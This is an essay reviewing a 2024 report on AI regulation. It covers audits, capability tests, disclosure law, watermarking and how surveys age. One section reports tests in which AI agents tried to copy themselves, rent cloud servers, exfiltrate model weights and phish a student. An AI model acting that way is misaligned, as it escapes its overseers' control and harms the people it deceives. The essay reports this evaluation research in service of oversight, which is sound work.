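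Convergence's report predicted that governments would not be content with companies testing themselves. In line with this, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. But the commitment is voluntary, and an audit of a company's controls may involve no testing of its models. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but not to use any. Article 43 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to more high-risk systems if self-checks prove inadequate.

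Overall, Cheng and McKernon were good at predicting the direction of policy but less good at predicting its form. They expected national governments to act, but in the United States most of the regulation came from the states.

### What AI systems could do

The report's main evidence on dangerous abilities is a 2023 pilot study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The researchers tested whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems. They built four agents, three on OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. Each agent combined a language model with a program that described the goal and carried out the model's plans, for example by running code or controlling a browser.

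The four agents attempted twelve tasks. All of them completed the easiest, finding a password stored in a file system. None tricked a university student into giving up login details, which required building a fake website and sending a convincing email. One agent researched a different person with the target's name, and its copy of the Harvard login page was unconvincing. The researchers concluded that the agents "were far from capable" of replicating and adapting on their own, but warned that better software around the model, further training or larger models could change the result.

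That warning was right. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested newer models on similar abilities in *RepliBench*. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usually succeeded within ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The models could rent cloud computers and copy model weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running. The institute did not consider them a credible threat then. Models have since improved a great deal, and as of December 2026 the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The 2023 study still shows clearly how such a test works, but its result is almost no evidence of what current systems can do.

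In the CBRN chapter, Cheng and McKernon cite studies by RAND and OpenAI which found that language models gave little more help with biological weapons than an internet search, but add that this might not last. A few pages later they write that AI is "demonstrably already capable" of making biological and chemical weapons easier to produce. Their strongest evidence is a specialised drug-discovery model that listed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours. This shows a danger in chemical design, but not that chatbots could help a novice make a biological weapon, which still requires laboratory work. The earlier, more cautious passage has held up better. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give novices meaningful help.

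The broader claim that governments lacked reliable safety tests has held up better. Cheng and McKernon argued that legislators could not require developers to pass specific tests until good ones existed. Lawmakers have since required developers to evaluate their models and publish or report the results instead, mostly letting them choose the tests. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the European Commission had not requested formal standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026. It relied on a code of practice instead.

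The report's statements about what AI systems could not do went out of date fastest. The METR study was already a year old when the report was published, and it described models that their developers had since replaced. In March 2024 Convergence Analysis wrote that there was "arguably only one" reputable outside organisation doing this kind of safety testing, but by May the report named two. The summary of US federal law stayed accurate a little longer, until almost all of it went out of date in one day. The accounts of the EU and China need corrections and new dates, but a reader in late 2026 would still recognise the laws they describe.

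## What can a newcomer learn from it, and what can a yearly review not do?

The best evidence that newcomers use the report is its place in the former governance course of BlueDot Impact, a non-profit. The course's fifth unit, *How AI is Governed Today*, lists it first among four core readings. The other three are AI Watch, the law firm White & Case's tracker of AI rules around the world; an analysis of governments' AI strategies; and an article on the veto of California's SB 1047. The unit includes the policy chapter of Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical report on AI, only as optional reading.

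This version of the list dates from autumn 2024 at the earliest, since Newsom vetoed the bill that September. BlueDot Impact (2024) published audio versions of other readings from the unit on 13 May, two weeks before the report came out, so it probably added the report to an existing unit. BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course* dates the last update to April 2025, after Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110.

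The public list gives no page range for the report, but BlueDot allowed two hours and twenty minutes for all four core readings. Few beginners could read 75 dense pages and three other texts in that time, so most participants probably read selected chapters, as Cheng and McKernon had advised.

AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course*, a page from BlueDot's earlier course site, describes eight weeks of reading and weekly small-group meetings, followed by a four-week project. BlueDot also let student societies and workplaces run their own versions with the same curriculum. Some people may have come across the report through these courses, though there seems to be no count of how many.

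BlueDot's current course is quite different. BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* describes 40 hours of work on the policy and institutional decisions that shape the most advanced AI. The outline in its *Power, Windows, and Dependencies* starts with how to evaluate claims about frontier models, then covers competing proposals, the concentration of power and open disputes. The outline has no unit on current law and doesn't list the report, so BlueDot appears to have dropped the report. BlueDot has promised past participants continued access to the old materials.

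Convergence Analysis' *2024 State of AI Regulatory Landscape* (2024) drew little response on the forums. On LessWrong, the collected report got 30 points and no comments. Eight of the chapters posted separately got 7 to 29 points each and two comments in total. Convergence's explanation of a method for forecasting AI progress, from the same month, got 57 points. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the report got 12 points and one friendly comment, from a reader who had not finished it.

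The eight posts drew two comments. That isn't necessarily a bad sign for a reference work, which gives people little to argue about, and it is consistent with Convergence's statement that the report was its most-read publication of the year. But Convergence had asked readers to point out errors, and two comments were unlikely to catch many.

Outside the forums, Sookman (2024), in *AI Regulation*, recommended the report to readers of a Canadian legal blog, in a summary first drafted by ChatGPT. The summary lists the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights among frameworks that "include mandates" for risk assessment, although the Blueprint is not binding. A newcomer who relied on the summary would have learned a mistake that the report itself doesn't make.

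There appears to be no study of what readers learned from the report. Almost the only evidence that it helps them is its place on the reading list, which shows that people who design courses thought it useful.

### The need for an introduction

The course designers were meeting a real need. In spring 2024, a newcomer who had found the field hard to navigate wrote a forum post called *Overview of introductory resources in AI Governance*, having discovered many resources "purely by chance", months after they would have been useful. The post sorts more than two dozen courses, career guides, newsletters and lists of links by what each is good for. It takes the viewpoint of someone who wants to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, which is roughly Convergence's viewpoint.

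Most of these resources help people find organisations, training, projects or news. One newsletter follows the EU AI Act, but nothing on the list mainly compares the laws in force. The report therefore met a narrower need than the one the post describes. A newcomer could learn from it what China required of a chatbot provider, but not where to look for a job or whose research to read.

The post ends by proposing that somebody improve the governance page of aisafety.info, a question-and-answer site about AI safety. It argues that mistakes in a wiki should get fixed because anyone can correct them. But it also mentions that the page already had broken links and an outdated list of organisations. Letting anyone edit a page evidently doesn't help much unless someone has the time to do it.

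### Which parts still teach

A reader in December 2026 can judge fairly well which passages of the report still hold by the kind of statement each one makes. Explanations of how a technique works, or why two policy aims conflict, have mostly lasted. For example, changes in the law don't affect the CBRN chapter's explanation that drug researchers use models to discard toxic compounds, and that someone who reverses the goal gets a ranked list of poisons.

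The precedents from aviation, workplace safety and medicine are still useful, as are the opening chapter's questions about whom a law binds and where in the supply chain it applies. A reader who brings those questions to California's SB 53 would notice that its duties fall on developers, not on businesses that only use a model. The reader should also ask when each duty starts and who checks that companies comply, two questions that Cheng and McKernon often skip.

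The outdated parts can't always be replaced by swapping whole chapters, because explanation and law often appear on the same page, as they do in the chapter on disclosures.

### Labels and watermarks

That chapter first distinguishes labels from watermarks. A label is a notice to people that AI made something. For example, images from DALL-E 2, an early OpenAI image generator, had five coloured squares in the bottom right corner, which anyone could see and crop out. A watermark is a signal in the content itself that software can detect but people usually don't notice.

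The simplest watermark in the chapter changes the least important digit of a binary number. The forum version, Convergence Analysis' *AI Disclosures* (2024), uses the number 73:

1001001 = 64 + 8 + 1 = 73

1001000 = 64 + 8 = 72

If 73 is the brightness of one colour in one pixel, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, nobody will see a change in its last binary digit. Software can read the last binary digit of each number in turn, so eight numbers can hold one letter of a hidden message. But compressing the image changes many of those digits and destroys the message.

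Cheng and McKernon call a watermark fragile if any small change destroys it, semi-robust if it survives innocent changes, and robust if it also survives deliberate attacks. Fragile watermarks are still useful because a missing one shows that somebody has altered the file. More robust methods adjust the patterns of light and dark across an image instead of single pixels. The collected edition adds that these methods hide the signal in the higher frequencies, meaning the finest patterns. This is doubtful because JPEG compression discards much of that detail, so designers often use the middle frequencies.

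Text is harder to watermark than images, because changing a few letters is more noticeable than changing a few thousand pixels. The chapter's statement that AI labs were not seriously considering hidden watermarks for text is out of date. Google DeepMind has since introduced one that slightly shifts a model's choices among likely next words. A detector can recognise the resulting pattern in a long enough passage, although heavy rewriting or translation weakens it.

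Convergence became more cautious about watermarks between the two versions. The forum post concludes that modern watermarks "are robust", whereas the report calls them "reasonably robust" and adds that few companies had adopted them. Both versions claim that watermarks make it possible to trace harmful content to a model and hold its developer legally accountable. That works only if the model adds a watermark, and people who run an open model on their own computers can often switch watermarking off.

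Visible labels have a different weakness. *In Transparency We Trust?* (Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh, 2024) points out that they depend on viewers noticing them and caring, and may do little about harm that has already happened. A label on a fake sexual image of a real person doesn't undo the humiliation. Cheng and McKernon treat labels mainly as an inexpensive defence against misinformation, where they make more sense.

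The legal half of the chapter needs replacing. In 2024 the three governments differed mainly in whether their rules were binding. China and the EU had written binding duties, as Tech Policy Press' *Two AI Transparency Concerns that Governments Should Align On* explains, while Executive Order 14110 in the US only told federal agencies to prepare a report and guidance.

China has since put its requirements into the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025. The Measures use nearly the same distinction as the report. Providers must add explicit labels that people can see or hear, and implicit labels in the metadata, the descriptive information stored with the file. The implicit label identifies the content as synthetic and names the provider. The Measures encourage hidden watermarks but don't require them.

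More significantly, social media platforms now have to check what users upload. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers. If the metadata doesn't but the user declares the file AI-made, the platform labels it as possibly generated. If the platform only finds other traces of AI, it labels the file as suspected. The Measures also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels. These rules address some of the failures Cheng and McKernon describe, although a screenshot still lacks the original file's metadata.

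The EU duties that the report lists under Article 52 are now in Article 50 and began to apply in August 2026. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable format. Possible methods include watermarks, metadata and cryptographic records of a file's origin (Center for Data Innovation, 2024). Generators already on the market got extra time to add the marks. A voluntary code of practice, due by June 2026 (Shadow AI Watch, 2026), gives companies a way to show that they comply.

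The Act divides these duties between developers and the organisations that use their systems, but Cheng and McKernon write as if nearly all of them fall on developers. The developer of an image generator must build in the hidden mark, while the organisation that uses it to make a deepfake must tell the audience. A newcomer who works for a newspaper or an advertising agency would need to know that.

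US states have taken over regulation in this area too. According to White & Case, California's SB 942 requires generators with more than a million monthly users to disclose AI content and offer a detection tool. Manatt's *AI Wrapped 2025* reports that other states added basic labelling requirements during 2025. The technical half of the chapter gives a newcomer enough background to read any of these laws.

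### How quickly reviews go out of date

Cheng and McKernon wrote in the abstract that they "plan to continually update this report as new regulation is developed", but no later edition seems to have appeared. Convergence hasn't given a reason, but a small, grant-funded organisation can easily lose the people or money for a yearly survey, and Cheng now works elsewhere.

In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania and colleagues (2007) measured how long medical reviews stay current. They followed 100 systematic reviews, which combine the results of all the suitable trials of a treatment, and looked for later evidence that would matter to doctors, such as news of a harm or a change of at least half in the size of a main effect. The median time before such evidence appeared was 5.5 years, but it appeared within two years of publication for 23 percent of the reviews, within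 one year for 15 percent, and by the time of publication for 7 percent.

Some of this ageing happens between research and publication. If the year is counted from the end of the literature search instead of from publication, only 4 percent of the reviews had a signal. The report has the same problem on a smaller scale, since its evaluations chapter was ten weeks old when the collected edition came out. A reader should therefore check the date of the research as well as the date on the cover.

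The comparison with medicine has limits. A drug's effect on the body stays roughly the same and new trials only improve the estimate, whereas a government can change the law itself, sometimes in a day. An average lifetime is therefore a poor guide to how long each part of a legal survey will last. The study also covered only high-quality reviews of randomised trials, and nobody seems to have done a similar study of AI law surveys.

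Legal changes are in one way easier to anticipate, because elections have known dates and the EU AI Act contains a timetable for its application. A legal review can therefore list dates when readers should check for changes. "2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape" could have listed January 2025, when a new US presidential term would begin.

Unlike a continually updated web page, an old edition preserves what informed people believed at a fixed date, so later readers can compare those beliefs with what happened. The report's forecasts would be much harder to score if Convergence had quietly revised them every few months.

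### Trackers and other yearly reviews

For current law, a newcomer is better off with a tracker. White & Case's AI Watch has a page for each jurisdiction and covers much the same points on each, including how the law defines AI and who enforces it. AGORA, an archive at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collects laws, standards and other policy documents, with summaries and subject tags. Both are good for finding out whether a rule exists and what it requires. They are much less help in understanding why a government might prefer a compute threshold, or what went wrong when another industry tried something similar.

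Trackers can also fall behind. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, last updated its global tracker in February 2024. At the end of that year, Sentinella (2024) acknowledged in *Tracking evolving policy paradigms in a hallmark year for AI governance* that the EU AI Act had passed since the update. So for most of 2024, Convergence's static report was newer than a tracker from a much larger organisation. The *AI Policy Tracker Tracker*, a catalogue of these trackers, finds moderate gaps in their coverage of court cases and countries outside the West. It finds a smaller gap in agency guidance, which, according to the catalogue, often matters more than statutes.

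A yearly review with regular editions combines some of the strengths of both. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, published *State of AI Governance, 2024* and followed it with *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026). The first edition adds India to Convergence's three jurisdictions and also compares company policies. It scores governments on five criteria, including support for innovation and the state's capacity to enforce its rules, and acknowledges that the scores are partly subjective.

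The choice of criteria shows how much a review depends on who writes it. Takshashila gives a lot of space to computing infrastructure and technological self-sufficiency, which matter to a country trying to build its own AI industry. Convergence gives a chapter to weapons of mass destruction. A newcomer would probably learn more about how viewpoint shapes a review from reading the two together than from any disclaimer.

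Yearly publication doesn't stop a review from going out of date either. Takshashila's first edition notes that Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, but it presents the AI diffusion framework, a Biden-era plan for controlling chip exports worldwide, as current US policy. The Trump administration abandoned the framework in May 2025. Morgan Lewis' *The New Rules of AI* (2025), a law firm's overview published that December, describes the delay to the EU's high-risk rules only as a proposal, because the delay didn't become law until the following July.

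Stanford's AI Index has the longest run of these reviews and is the most useful for trends. Its 2024 edition counted 25 AI-related regulations in the United States in 2023, up from one in 2016. Such a count is easy to repeat every year, but it gives a minor reporting rule the same weight as a major export control, and it can't show whether either changed what companies do.

The effects of rules are harder to survey because the evidence is scattered across investigations, fines and court cases. In *Top 10 enforcement patterns*, techieray, who maintains the Global AI Regulation Tracker, first reports that privacy regulators are the most active enforcers against AI, using existing laws. Italy's data protection authority, for example, temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted its AI Act.
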